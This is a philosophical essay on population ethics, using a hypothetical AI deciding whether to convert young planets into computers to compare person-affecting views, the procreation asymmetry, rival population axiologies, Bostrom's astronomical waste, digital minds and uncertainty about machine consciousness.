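Some philosophers count only choice-independent beings, who exist whatever the agent does. Thornley calls this view necessitarianism in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*. On this view, the people who will live above the buried tank count because they would have lived there anyway, but the victims of the Risky Policy do not, because they would not have existed under the safer policy.

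Roberts's view, which she calls variabilism, gives every possible being moral consideration but counts only some of their losses. A being suffers a loss in an outcome if it has less welfare there than it could have had, and the loss counts only if the being exists at some time in that outcome. If the AI converts Planet C, Tavi loses 40 units of welfare, but the loss does not count because she never exists. If the AI spares the planet but pollutes it, and the same Tavi evolves with a life worth 10, her loss of 30 counts in full.

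### Two versions of Planet C

The four views lead to different verdicts when the choice affects both existing beings and potential ones. In the happy case, converting Planet C is worth +100 to existing beings, and leaving it alone would produce animals whose lives total +1,000. In the miserable case, conversion is worth −100 to existing beings, and the animals' lives would total −1,000. Leaving the planet alone is worth 0 to existing beings in both cases.

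In the figures, beings have zero welfare in outcomes where they don't exist. Philosophers dispute whether existence can be compared with non-existence, but using zero allows all four views to be applied to the same numbers. Another assumption is that the AI should choose the outcome with the highest total welfare for those who count or, on variabilism, the smallest total of losses that count. The rule for variabilism is added here because, as Thornley notes, Roberts states only which losses matter, not how they determine what we ought to do.

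| View | Happy case: convert / leave alone | Verdict | Miserable case: convert / leave alone | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presentism | 100 / 0 | Convert | −100 / 0 | Leave alone |
| Actualism, if the AI converts | 100 / 0 | Converting is right | −100 / 0 | Converting is wrong |
| Actualism, if the AI leaves the planet alone | 100 / 1,000 | Leaving alone is right | −100 / −1,000 | Leaving alone is wrong |
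| Only choice-independent beings count | 100 / 0 | Convert | −100 / 0 | Leave alone |
| Variabilism (losses that count) | 0 / 100 | Convert | 100 / 1,000 | Convert |

Presentism and the choice-independent restriction agree here because the beings who exist now are also the only ones who would exist under both options. In the miserable case, both views imply that the AI should spare existing beings a modest burden by allowing ten times as much misery, which is hard to accept. Thornley uses a similar example, adapted from one by Caspar Hare, in which someone imposes a small burden on others to prevent the creation of a huge number of people with awful lives. If those people's welfare does not matter, she acts wrongly, but she seems to have done the right thing.

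Variabilism avoids this result. If the AI leaves the miserable planet alone, the animals exist and suffer, so their losses count, and the AI should give up the 100 to prevent them. Of the four views, variabilism fits best with the thought that one may decline, for their own sake, to create a million tormented minds.

In the happy case, however, variabilism and the two views that agreed with each other would also favour converting Planet C if conversion were worth +1 to existing beings instead of +100 and the evolved lives totalled a billion instead of a thousand. Thornley describes a human version, in which the present generation will live wonderful lives regardless, but there will be no later generations unless someone endures the small pain of scratching a finger. Many person-affecting views, which make the importance of someone's welfare depend on whether or when they exist, forbid the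 scratch if only welfare is at stake. People who find that absurd will struggle to accept that a trivial gain could justify converting Planet C.

### When the status of an act depends on whether it happens

Actualism has two rows in the table because its verdict depends on what the AI does. Philosophers call this normative variance, meaning that whether an act is right depends on whether the agent performs it. In the happy case, converting the planet is right if the AI does it, because the animals never exist and everyone who does exist is better off. Leaving the planet alone is also right if the AI does that, because the animals then actually exist and gain far more than anyone else loses.

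In the miserable case, whichever choice the AI makes turns out to be wrong. If it converts the planet, only existing beings count, and they have lost 100 for no benefit. If it holds back, the suffering animals come to exist and therefore count, so it should have converted the planet.

Caspar Hare (2007), in *Voices from another world*, made cases of this kind a leading objection to actualism. (He is not R. M. Hare, who defended the golden rule argument.) Spencer (2021), in *The procreative asymmetry and the impossibility of elusive permission*, quotes Caspar Hare's description of the agent as "weakly fated to do what you ought not to do". The agent could act rightly, but knows in advance that whatever it does will turn out to have been wrong. Gustafsson adds that this isn't a moral dilemma in the usual sense, where every option is wrong, because there is always a right option that the agent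 didn't take. Bykvist, in a passage that Spencer also quotes, says the existence of a right option is cold comfort.

The happy case is less paradoxical, but actualism still doesn't help the AI decide. To find out whether conversion is right, the AI must know whether it will convert, and by then it has no reason to deliberate. Bykvist regards this as a serious difficulty for any theory with normative variance. Broome finds it implausible that what we ought to do should depend on what we do, and he considers this enough to reject actualism.

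One could try to avoid the variance by judging each act by the interests of those who would exist if the agent performed it. Caspar Hare calls this view weak actualism and the version in the table strong actualism. In the miserable case, weak actualism makes both acts wrong, whichever the AI chooses. In the happy case, converting the planet and leaving it alone are each best for those who would exist if the AI did that, so both acts look obligatory, though the AI can't do both. Gustafsson says that weak actualism violates compelling principles of the logic of obligation.

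Caspar Hare concludes that we have to consider the interests of people who will never exist. His own proposal relies on what he calls *de dicto* goodness, which compares whoever fills a role in one outcome with whoever fills it in another. For example, if a school hires better teachers, next year's pupils may be better off than next year's pupils would otherwise have been, even if the new teachers attract different children. As with the young girl's "first child", the comparison needs somebody to fill the role in both outcomes. Complete conversion would leave nobody to fill it, so the comparison does not show that complete conversion is bad for anyone.

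### When actualism is worse for everyone who counts

Gustafsson raises a more serious objection to actualism than normative variance, which an actualist could accept as an oddity. His objection shows that actualism fails the people whose interests it is meant to protect.

In his first case, an agent can stop at once, which gives Alice a welfare of 3 and means that Bob never exists. If the agent goes on, Bob will exist, and the agent must then choose between giving Alice 2 and Bob 5, or giving Alice 4 and Bob 1. Bob counts at that second choice, so an actualist who adds up welfare would choose the first option, which has a total of 7 rather than 5. Foreseeing this, the agent stops at once, since only Alice will then be actual, and 3 is better for her than 2. But Alice would have had 4 if the agent had gone on and chosen the second option, so following actualism leaves the only person who counts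 worse off than she could have been.

Gustafsson argues against actualism, but the choice-independent restriction has the same problem. Bob does not count at the first choice, because the agent may never create him, but he counts at the second, because by then he will exist whatever the agent does.

In Gustafsson's second case, following actualism leads to an outcome that is worse for everyone who exists. His numbers can be applied to Planet C. The AI can convert the planet now, which gives existing beings 2, or wait for better equipment. If it waits, it can then either convert the planet, which gives existing beings 3, or spare it, which gives them 1 and lets animals evolve whose lives total 7. Suppose the AI knows that it would spare the planet if it waited. The animals would then be future actual beings, and actualism would approve of sparing the planet because the total of 8 is more than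 3. But if the AI converts the planet now, the animals never exist, so actualism counts only the existing beings, who get 2 instead of the 1 they would get if it waited. The AI therefore converts now, although waiting and then converting would have given the same population 3.

An actualist might answer that the AI should act on the best plan it could carry out, whether or not it would see the plan through. It ought then to wait, which avoids the problem. Gustafsson replies with a third case. The agent can stop at once, leaving Alice alone at 1. If it goes on, it can either end with Alice at 2 and Bob at −8, or continue to a last choice between Alice and Bob both at −2 and Alice alone at −1. The agent would in fact stop at once, so only Alice counts at the start, and the best plan for her is to go on and end with her at 2. Once the agent had gone on, it would in fact end with both at −2,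 so Bob would count too, and the best plan would then be to end with Alice alone at −1. An agent that followed actualism at each stage would therefore leave Alice at −1, when it could have stopped at the start and left her at 1.

The problem arises because the set of beings who count changes over time. In the Planet C example, the AI gives the animals no weight now but expects to give them full weight later, so it rushes to act before that happens. It could avoid this rush if it could bind its later self to convert the planet, but it would then be preventing itself from doing what its own theory would otherwise require.

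### Spencer's defence of normative variance

Spencer agrees that strong actualism fails but thinks a better version is defensible. He separates two kinds of normative variance that critics tend to reject together. An act is attractively permissible if it is permissible when the agent performs it but not otherwise. It is elusively permissible if it is permissible only as long as the agent doesn't perform it. Spencer thinks acts can be attractively permissible but never elusively permissible.

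Spencer's main examples involve pressing a button to create someone. Joy would have a happy life, and nobody else would be affected. If we create her, we can look back and be glad, and it seems that not creating her would have been a mistake. If we don't create her, we have nothing to regret. Spencer thinks this difference in hindsight reflects a real difference in what was permissible. Misery would have a wretched life, and creating her looks like a bad idea in hindsight whether or not we did it. Yet strong actualism implies that creating her was permissible if we didn't do it. If the only alternative to creating Misery is to create Moremisery, whose life would be even worse, strong actualism implies that anyone who creates Misery ought to have created Moremisery.

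To explain why permission can be attractive but not elusive, Spencer proposes a principle he calls Stability: a fact can make an act permissible only if it would still have been a fact had the agent performed the act. Otherwise, nobody could ever use the permission. He thinks the same holds for belief. Someone's evidence may suggest that they would make a good politician, but if believing this would be strong evidence that they would not, the original evidence does not entitle them to the belief.

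On the resulting view, stable actualism, an option passes if it is best for those who actually exist and would also be best for those who would exist if the agent chose it. Where at least one option passes, the permissible options are exactly those that do. In the happy case, this gives the same result as before, and whichever option the AI chooses is the right one. In the miserable case, neither option passes, so stable actualism needs a further rule. Spencer considers two:

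- **Hardline actualism** permits only options that pass. Both options are then wrong, and the AI faces a true dilemma.
- **Hierarchical actualism** falls back on the option with the least regret, meaning the smallest shortfall from what would have been best for those who exist if the agent chooses it. Converting falls short by 100, and leaving the planet alone by 900, so the AI should convert.

The hierarchical version gets the miserable case right, and Spencer's point about hindsight is persuasive. It would be odd for Tavi's contemporaries to think that the AI had been equally free to prevent them all, and just as odd for anyone to mourn them if it had done so. But an AI still deciding about the happy planet learns only that it will approve of whatever it does. That may be acceptable for a couple deciding whether to have a child, who can reasonably do as they like, but it is less satisfying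 when an entire history of animal life depends on the decision.

A later objection applies to stable actualism as well as the older versions. Campbell and Kaczmarek (2025), in *The Parent Trap*, imagine Wilma, who has a genetic disease that would make any child of hers miserable unless she first had a very burdensome treatment. If she stays childless, her welfare is 10. If she has a child without treatment, hers is 12 and the child's is −1. If she has the treatment and then a child, hers is 2 and the child's is 10. If she stays childless, she is the only actual person affected, and she would have been better off with the miserable child, so actualism condemns her decision. It also condemns having the miserable child, since with the treatment their total welfare would have been 12 instead of 11. Wilma can avoid doing wrong only by having the treatment and the child, which leaves her much worse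 off. Both of Spencer's completed views give the same result.

Suppose the AI could exploit Planet C either with few resources, leaving its animals wretched, or with more resources, letting them flourish. On these views, having the cruel option could make simple conversion wrong and oblige the AI to use the extra resources so that the animals flourish. Someone who objects to conversion might welcome this result, but it's difficult to see why the animals should gain a claim to exist merely because the AI could have mistreated them.

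### Preventing good lives and preventing bad ones

Spencer wants to explain a pair of beliefs that most people seem to hold: that we have reason not to create a miserable life, for the sake of the person who would live it, and that we have no such reason to create a happy one. McMahan named this the Asymmetry, and philosophers now usually call it the procreation asymmetry. Jan Narveson expressed a similar thought in a slogan that Thornley quotes: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people."

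The asymmetry implies that the AI has no reason to spare Planet C for the sake of the good lives that converting it would prevent. If the lives would be bad, their badness is a reason to prevent them. The asymmetry is therefore incompatible with the fourth premise for good lives, and it supports roughly the reverse for miserable ones.

This combination can look inconsistent. *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* uses actualism to explain the worry. The obvious reason for being neutral about Joy is that, if we don't create her, she is merely possible and has no interests to consider. But the same is true of Misery if we don't create her. If merely possible people don't count, it seems we fulfilled no obligation to Misery by not creating her, but if they do count, we seem to have failed Joy. Under strong actualism in the table, it is wrong to leave the miserable planet alone, but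 it is also wrong to convert it to prevent the misery.

Cohen tries to keep actualism while explaining the asymmetry. He accepts that what is really permissible depends on which beings are actual. But an agent who has not yet acted doesn't know which history is actual, so it must aim at what it can expect to be right. It can expect that creating a miserable child will leave an actual person worse off than necessary, but it can expect no such shortfall from declining to create a happy one. Cohen says that his view yields the same verdicts as a principle of minimising harm. On that principle, the AI compares how far short each option would leave those who would then exist. As on variabilism, it would convert Planet C in both cases, because converting gives a shortfall of 0 rather than 100 in the happy case, and 100 rather than 1,000 in the miserable one. Unlike strong actualism, this principle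 can guide an AI that has not yet decided.

Others explain the asymmetry through the complaints that people could make. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non Identity Problem*, imagines a button that would create Eve, who would have 60 happy years. If nobody presses it, she never exists, and she has no "ghostly" complaint about that. Another button would create Zeke, whose life would be miserable. If someone presses it, Zeke will exist and have a complaint, which an agent can take into account in advance by not pressing the button. This view is close to variabilism, and it answers the charge of inconsistency fairly well, because it holds that Eve and Zeke both matter but that only Zeke could ever be wronged.

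Johann Frick defends the asymmetry differently in a 2020 article on conditional reasons, by comparing welfare with promising. We have reason to keep the promises we make, but no reason to make promises just so that we can keep them. Someone who makes no promises is no more at fault than someone who makes many and keeps them all. Frick thinks our reasons to care about welfare take the same form: if we create someone, we have reason to ensure that their life goes well. Creating a miserable being violates this standard, while creating a happy being and creating nobody both satisfy it.

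Frick's account fits a wider pattern, which counts in its favor. Li, in *Asymmetries of Value-Based Reasons*, observes that we have no reason of self-interest to acquire a desire just because it would be satisfied. For example, the pleasure of satisfying a craving for tap water gives us no reason to acquire one. The main doubt is whether a good life resembles a kept promise. Keeping a promise mostly avoids a failure, whereas Tavi's enjoyment of a warm rock in the sun seems worth something in itself. Someone who already thinks more happiness is worth having will find the comparison unconvincing. Frick would reply that happiness matters because it matters to someone.

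The simplest version of the asymmetry faces a more practical difficulty when applied to an actual planet. Suppose Planet C would produce a trillion animals with good lives and a thousand with wretched ones. The wretched lives count in favour of conversion, and the good lives do not count against it. Since any large population of wild animals will include some that suffer terribly, the asymmetry would require preventing good lives rather than just permit it.

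Defenders can avoid this by allowing good lives to compensate for bad ones without requiring anyone to create them. Thornley classifies person-affecting views partly by how much compensation they allow. "Very hard" views never permit adding good lives if doing so also adds a bad one or harms someone who exists anyway. "Hard" views permit adding a mixture of good and bad lives if the good ones are good enough, but not if this harms anyone who exists anyway. "Soft" views may permit even that. For a mixed population on Planet C, a very hard view would require conversion if letting the animals evolve counts as creating them. A hard view would permit the AI to leave the planet alone if this harmed nobody who exists anyway. A soft view might also permit leaving it alone in the happy case, even though existing beings would lose 100, but none of the three views would require it.

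### Benatar's stronger asymmetry

The South African philosopher David Benatar goes much further in his 2006 book *Better Never to Have Been*. He holds that pain is bad and pleasure is good, but that the absence of pain is good even if nobody enjoys it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if it deprives somebody. Suppose that Tavi's life, worth 40 overall, would contain 50 units of pleasure and 10 of pain. If she never exists, the absence of her pain is an advantage, and the absence of her pleasure is no disadvantage. On this view, it is therefore better for her never to exist, even if the only pain in her life would be a single bad afternoon.

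Benatar concludes that coming into existence always harms any being that will suffer at all. This leads naturally to antinatalism, which *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* (Roberts, 2025) describes as the view that human extinction is better than human survival, even if the additional people would have been happy and would have made nobody else worse off. Applied to planets, it implies that preventing good lives is an improvement. An AI that converted every young, wet planet it could reach would be sparing those planets' potential inhabitants harm, and leaving any such planet alone would need justification.

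Benatar supports his asymmetry partly by pointing to attitudes it would explain. We feel sad for people who suffer in a distant country, but not for the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited island. Similarly, hardly anyone seems to grieve for the beings who might have lived on a lifeless planet such as Mars.

But Frick's conditional reasons explain these attitudes equally well without treating the absence of pain as a positive good. On his account, an empty island contains no failures. Benatar also needs to explain why the absence of pain can be good even if it is good for nobody, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if it is bad for someone. Without that explanation, it would be reckless to rely on his asymmetry to justify preventing trillions of beings from living lives they would have enjoyed.

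At the other extreme, Chappell (2016), in *Rethinking the Asymmetry*, thinks that the procreation asymmetry is attractive only at first sight. In his view, we do have reason to bring good lives into existence, and other principles explain why people feel otherwise. In *Stable Actualism and Asymmetries of Regret* (2021), a blog post on Spencer's article, he accounts for the feeling that existing people come first by allowing a modest partiality towards beings who are actual independently of the choice. If existing beings got five times the usual weight, conversion in the happy case would count for 500 against 1,000, and the AI should leave the planet alone. Conversion would be justified only if the weight were more than ten. This version of the claim that the actual outweighs the merely possible is much easier to defend than the claim that the merely possible count for nothing, but it does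 not justify conversion when the AI has little to gain.

### Splitting one person into two

Many people accept person-affecting views, which give extra good lives no claim to exist, because these views seem to avoid two unwelcome implications. If every additional happy life makes an outcome better, we might have to replace a world of wonderful lives with an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living, or make great sacrifices for people who may never exist. Thornley argues that person-affecting views avoid these implications only because people reproduce by having children instead of by dividing.

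He imagines that surgeons can split Anna's brain and put each half into an exact replica of her body. The two resulting people, Lefty and Righty, would both have her memories and character, and her stream of consciousness would continue unbroken into both of theirs. Anna's life will be worth 80 without the operation. If she has it, she will have 70 beforehand, and Lefty and Righty will each have 100 afterward. Anyone who holds a person-affecting view has to decide whether Lefty and Righty are extra people, like Tavi, or whether their welfare counts as Anna's does.

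If they are extra, most of these views imply that Anna should not split, because 80 is more than 70. But splitting seems much better for her. If only Lefty survived the operation, Anna would have everything that matters in survival and another 100 units of good life. It is hard to believe that this would become a loss if Righty survived too, and Parfit asked of a similar case how a double success could be a failure.

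Giving Lefty and Righty half weight doesn't solve the problem. Suppose splitting gives Anna 10 before the operation, and Lefty and Righty 60 each afterwards. At half weight, the total is 10 + 30 + 30 = 70, which is less than the 80 she would have without splitting. Thornley compares this with a split that gives Anna 10, Lefty 90 and Righty 10. That split seems better for Anna than staying whole, since her 10 and Lefty's 90 already add up to 100, and Righty's modest but good life doesn't make her worse off. The split with two lives of 60 seems better still, because its total is higher and more equally distributed. Half weighting therefore forbids a split that seems better for Anna than staying whole, even though it is supposed to put her first.

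If Lefty and Righty are instead not extra, their welfare counts in full and the unwelcome results return. Any of these views that adds up welfare and requires us to do what is best would require us, if we could, to split each of a few people with wonderful lives into a vast number of people with lives barely worth living. Thornley also imagines humans who reproduce by dividing every 70 years, somewhat like amoebae. They might have to give up nearly everything that made their lives good for a tiny chance of producing enormous numbers of successors.

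A defender could answer that these sacrifices are less troubling because the people who make them benefit by living on in their successors. Thornley doubts that this makes much difference when the sacrifice is enormous and the chance of success is one in a million, though he admits he has no further arguments for this. He has a better answer about the vast population of splittees. Each of them is a continuation of someone who could have had a wonderful life but has a barely tolerable one instead, which seems worse than creating mediocre lives from nothing.

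The case is less far-fetched for an AI than for Anna. If a mind can run on a computer, someone could presumably copy it, and both copies would remember being the original. An AI that held a person-affecting view and copied a mind would have to decide whether it had created an extra being or given an existing one a second future.

None of this gives Tavi a claim against the AI. Nobody alive today stands to her as Anna stands to Lefty, and the AI can still hold that she doesn't count unless it lets her exist. But if Thornley is right, it can no longer defend that position by saying the alternative would force us to trade wonderful lives for huge numbers of mediocre ones.

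## Comparing the lives prevented with the lives created

The third premise of the argument without a victim is that, other things being equal, an outcome without Tavi and the other animals of Planet C would be worse than an outcome with them. The argument does not require Tavi to have a claim against the AI. To assess the premise, we need a population axiology, a theory that ranks outcomes containing different numbers of beings from better to worse. Other things may not be equal, however. If the AI uses its new computers to run minds that enjoy their existence, those lives belong in the comparison too.

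### Four ways to rank outcomes

Suppose that n beings ever live in an outcome, and that w₁, w₂ and so on up to wₙ stand for the welfare in each of their lives. On the total view, the value V of the outcome is the sum:

V = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

On the total view, every life worth living makes the outcome better, whoever lives it. The best-known difficulty with this view is what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Ten billion people whose lives are worth 100 each are a worse outcome than two trillion people whose lives are worth 1 each, because the larger population has twice the total wellbeing. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, does not reject the total view for this reason. He thinks our intuitions about such cases may be untrustworthy and that every rival theory also has unwelcome implications.

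On the average view, what matters is the welfare of a typical life:

V = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / n

This avoids the repugnant conclusion but leads to the sadistic conclusion, that adding a few miserable lives can be better than adding many good ones. It happens when the good lives are below the existing average and numerous enough to lower it more than the miserable ones would.

On the critical-level view, a life improves the outcome only if its welfare is above some level c:

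V = (w₁ − c) + (w₂ − c) + … + (wₙ − c)

If c is 2, a life at +3 adds 1 to the value of the outcome. A life at +1 subtracts 1, even though it is good for whoever lives it. Enough of these mildly good lives can therefore be worse than a few lives of torment, which is the sadistic conclusion again. It is also hard to say why the level should be 2 rather than 1 or 4. (If c is 0, this is the total view.)

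On a suffering-focused view, added happiness does not improve an outcome at all. If s₁ to sₙ stand for the suffering in each life, the simplest version is:

V = −(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

Knutsson (2024) defends a view of this kind. He recommends a theory by Wolf that ranks outcomes by how much misery they contain and uses other principles only to break ties. The difficulty is that, under this theory, no number of blissful lives could make up for one extra headache, and no outcome could be better than an empty universe.

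Knutsson accepts this, and thinks that the best possible population size is zero. He complains that philosophers treat such implications as refutations, when most people finding a view implausible is hardly an argument against it. Most people can be wrong, but Knutsson also thinks that disagreements in this field come down mainly to differences in judgement, and his own refusal to let one being's happiness make up for another's misery is such a judgement. He quotes Christoph Fehige's comparison of a person with no frustrated desires to a barrel full to the rim. Removing a glass of water makes the barrel less full, and nothing can make it more than full. The comparison illustrates the view well, but it will persuade only those who already think that happiness is the absence of a shortfall.

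### A worked comparison

An example shows how much the choice of theory matters. Suppose 1,000 existing beings have lives worth +5 whatever the AI does. If the AI leaves Planet C alone, 1,000 animals will evolve there with lives worth +1. If it leaves Planet B alone, there is a 1% chance that the same animals will evolve there. If the AI converts either planet, it will create 100 digital minds with lives worth +3.

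To apply the suffering-focused view, suppose also that each animal's life contains 6 units of enjoyment and 5 of suffering, while each digital mind's life contains 3 units of enjoyment and no suffering. The last row of the table gives only the suffering that each option adds, so lower figures are better.

| View | Convert either planet | Leave B alone | Leave C alone | Verdict on B | Verdict on C |
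|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 5,300 | 5,010 | 6,000 | Convert | Spare |
| Average | 4.82 | 4.98 | 3.00 | Spare | Convert |
| Critical level of 2 | 3,100 | 2,990 | 2,000 | Convert | Convert |
| Suffering-focused | 0 | 50 | 5,000 | Convert | Convert |

On the total view, Planet C's animals are worth 1,000 and the digital minds 300, so the AI should spare Planet C. Planet B's animals are worth 10 in expectation, so the AI should convert it. The AI should spare a planet like B only if the chance of animals evolving there is above 30%.

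The average view gives the opposite verdicts. If the AI leaves Planet B alone, there is a 99% chance that the average stays at 5 and a 1% chance that it falls to 3, so the expected average is 4.98. This is higher than the 4.82 that results from adding digital minds, but only because Planet B will probably stay empty. If astronomers found that the planet had more than about a 9% chance of producing animals, the average view would favour converting it. An objector who cares about the animals therefore has little reason to welcome the average view's support.

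The average view is even less plausible if the digital minds are miserable. Suppose that conversion creates 100 minds whose lives are worth −10. The average is then 4,000 / 1,100, or 3.64, which is still higher than the 3.0 that results from letting Planet C's animals evolve. The view's verdicts also depend on how well off the existing beings are, even if they live in another galaxy and will never hear of either planet. If their lives were worth 0.5 instead of 5, the average view would imply that the AI should spare Planet C and convert Planet B.

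On the critical-level view, the verdicts depend on the level. If it is below about 0.8, they are the same as on the total view. Between 0.8 and 3.2, the AI should convert both planets. Above 3.2, it should spare Planet B, because even the digital minds' lives make the outcome worse, and convert Planet C, because a thousand animals would make it worse still.

The third premise of the victimless argument is therefore true on the total view and false, in this example, on the other three. Even on the total view, the premise is of limited use to the objector, because it establishes only that the loss of the animals' lives counts against conversion, and the lives that the AI creates count in favour.

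### Bostrom's astronomical waste

With more realistic numbers, the total view no longer supports the objection. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how many lives are lost because nobody is using the energy of the stars. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, to have about 10^13 stars. He cited estimates that advanced technology could get 10^42 computing operations per second out of the resources around one star, and that a human brain performs about 10^17 or fewer. One star could then support 10^25 human-like minds at a time, and the supercluster 10^38. If each life lasts about a century, roughly 10^38 lives are lost for every century of delay. Even if everyone were biological and each star supported only ten billion people, the supercluster would hold 10^23 people at a time.

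Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should put lowering the risk of catastrophe ahead of expanding sooner. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a few years' delay loses only a tiny fraction of what is possible, whereas a catastrophe that prevented expansion would lose nearly all of it. He calculated that, for a utilitarian, lowering the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. The reference entry *astronomical waste* notes that although Bostrom coined the phrase for the costs of delay, writers now typically use it for the costs of failed or flawed expansion.

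Bostrom's way of counting possible lives is the same as the one used in the victimless argument. An objector who says that conversion is worse because a trillion animals never live cannot consistently ignore the digital minds that never live if the AI doesn't convert the planet. Suppose that Planet C's metal would increase the computing capacity around its star by only one part in a trillion. On Bostrom's figures, that would be enough to run ten trillion human-like minds at once, ten times the number of animals that were supposed to live on Planet C over its whole history. The figure of a trillion animals was invented, and Earth's seas may contain that many fish at one time, so a real planet could produce far more animals. But an AI that used more of the star's energy could easily run more minds too.

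The comparison assumes that the AI needs Planet C to create these minds. If it still has barren rocks to use, it can make the same minds from those, so it loses nothing for now by sparing Planet C. Bostrom's reasoning about delay suggests that an AI would lose little by using planets with water last.

### What digital minds could claim

The worked example gave the digital minds lives worth +3, but this may be much too low. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that such minds could get far more welfare out of a given amount of resources than humans can. They call a being of this kind a super-beneficiary. (The idea goes back to Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a creature that gains so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarians seem obliged to sacrifice everyone to it.)

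Copying software takes moments, so a few digital minds could soon become billions. They would also need little energy. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's illustrations, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month keeps ten digital minds running for a year, which is 120 times as much life. Computer hardware is so much faster than neurons that a digital mind might also fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year.

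Digital minds could also have a better balance of pleasure and pain. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution made pains more intense than pleasures because an animal can lose much more in a moment than it can gain. An animal caught in a fire for a few seconds may lose all the offspring it would have had, whereas no single meal or mating would add nearly as many. Designers would not have to copy this imbalance. If Shulman and Bostrom are right, that is a reason both to lower the estimate for evolved animals and to raise it for digital minds.

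Some ways of creating high welfare look too easy. If a life goes well to the extent that its subject gets what it wants, a programmer could create minds with excellent lives by making them want only that there be at least fourteen stars. Some philosophers would exclude such preferences as unreasonable, and it does seem wrong to dismantle a planet to create such minds. But Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could also have love, knowledge, friendship and achievement, which are harder to dismiss as sources of welfare.

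Shulman and Bostrom propose two principles under which beings that have the same conscious experience and function in the same way have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. These principles conflict with the view that Tavi's life is worth more because she is a real animal. Tavi could still deserve more concern than a digital mind that experienced less than she did, but not because she was made of flesh or because evolution produced her. Anyone who wants to treat evolved life as special has to appeal to something other than welfare.

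Shulman and Bostrom are mostly concerned with conflicts between digital minds and humans. People can argue about whether there is any reason to create digital minds, but that argument no longer matters once the minds exist. On a simple utilitarian view, humans should then hand over everything, even if they die out as a result. Shulman and Bostrom prefer a compromise that gives 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. On the total view, this is about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. Humans might also find it more than 90% as good as keeping everything, because advanced technology would create so much wealth.

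A similar compromise could protect young planets. A planet like the Earth has about three millionths of the Sun's mass and receives less than a billionth of its light, so an AI that could use the whole star would give up much less than 0.01% of its resources by sparing the planet. But humans already exist and can ask for a share, while Planet C has nobody to ask for one. An AI that accepted the total view and Bostrom's figures would also see that even this small share could support an enormous number of minds.

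Digital lives could also go badly. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to delete minds as soon as a better version is available, which could mean vast numbers of short lives. They also want safeguards against the mass production of misery, since a technology that produces welfare efficiently could probably do the same with suffering. On the total view, this could make conversion very bad even if life would never have evolved on the planet.

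### Whether the computers would feel anything

All these calculations assume that the digital minds are conscious. Gottlieb holds that a being has welfare only if it is capable of phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be that being. A dog in pain is conscious in this sense, but a stone presumably is not. If computers are not conscious either, an AI could fill a galaxy with machines that talk about their happiness but feel none. Bostrom has compared such a civilisation to a Disneyland without children.

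Philosophers disagree about how likely this is. David Chalmers thinks that a computer which reproduced a human brain in fine enough detail would be conscious, given the actual laws of nature. Ned Block is inclined to think that only living things can be conscious. A few philosophers allow that a machine with goals could have moral status without being conscious, so a galaxy without consciousness might still contain beings that matter morally.

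Suppose the computers in the worked example feel nothing and benefit no one else. On the total view, the AI should then spare both planets, because converting either one leaves the total at 5,000, compared with 5,010 for sparing Planet B and 6,000 for sparing Planet C. On the average and critical-level views, it should convert both, because creating nobody is better than allowing lives at +1. The suffering-focused verdicts don't change, because on that view a happy mind is worth no more than an unconscious machine.

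If the AI is unsure whether its computers would be conscious, it can multiply the 300 units by the probability that they would. On the total view, it should still convert Planet B if this probability is above about 3%. No probability would justify converting Planet C, because even the full 300 units are less than 1,000.

Nobody knows whether any AI system has welfare today. In April 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, began a research programme on the welfare of its models and said there was no scientific consensus on whether current or future AI systems could be conscious. Later that year it gave some Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations, in case such conversations could harm them. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude still describes the model's moral status as deeply uncertain.

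These steps show that at least one developer takes the possibility seriously, but they are not evidence that its models feel anything. A model trained on human writing can describe pain and pleasure fluently whether or not it has felt either, so its reports are weak evidence of feeling. An AI that could dismantle planets might understand consciousness much better than we do. But if it were wrong about whether its machines were conscious, it could replace every animal that would have evolved on thousands of worlds with machines that experience nothing.

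### Whether it would be good to spread life

The example also assumed that evolved animals would have lives worth +1. The debate about directed panspermia, the deliberate seeding of lifeless planets with microbes, gives reasons to doubt this. That debate is relevant to conversion because, as we have seen, a reason to start life on Planet A for the sake of good lives is also a reason to spare Planet C.

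Sivula (2022) sets out the case for seeding in *The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia*. If life is rare, microbes sent to planets around long-lived stars could allow it to continue long after Earth has become uninhabitable. Humans might also destroy themselves before sending any. Sivula connects this with longtermism, the view that anyone who wants to do the most good should try to influence the long-term future because so much of what matters will happen then. His argument relies partly on life being valuable in itself, but a version based on welfare also works if the animals that eventually evolve have good lives.

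Sivula adds that we should lean towards seeding if we are unsure how much extra life is worth. More life may always be better, each addition may be worth less than the last, or additional life may make no difference. Extra life doesn't make the outcome worse on any of these views, so seeding seems fairly safe apart from its cost. But Sivula leaves out the critical-level view, on which animals at +1 make the outcome worse, and Knutsson's view, on which any animal that suffers does so. Seeding is therefore a risk for someone who takes either view seriously.

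Seeding can also prevent life. Sivula points out that microbes from Earth might stop a planet from producing its own life, which might have been entirely different. He mentions a proposal by the physicist Claudius Gros to choose planets that could support life but could not start it because they had oxygen from the beginning. To avoid harming native organisms, Sivula also suggests that probes could go to newly formed planets, where life would not have had time to emerge. This would protect undetected life, but it would send the microbes to young planets like B and C, where they could prevent the most future life.

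### Suffering in the wild

The most serious objection to seeding is that the animals might have bad lives. Most animals that have ever lived died soon after they hatched, though people tend to picture wild animals as healthy adults of large species. Sivula gives the examples of bullfrogs, which lay 6,000 to 20,000 eggs per season, and trout, which lay 200 to 6,000. Only a handful of the young reach adulthood. The others starve, fall ill or get eaten. Many die before they can feel anything, but a great many can already feel when they die.

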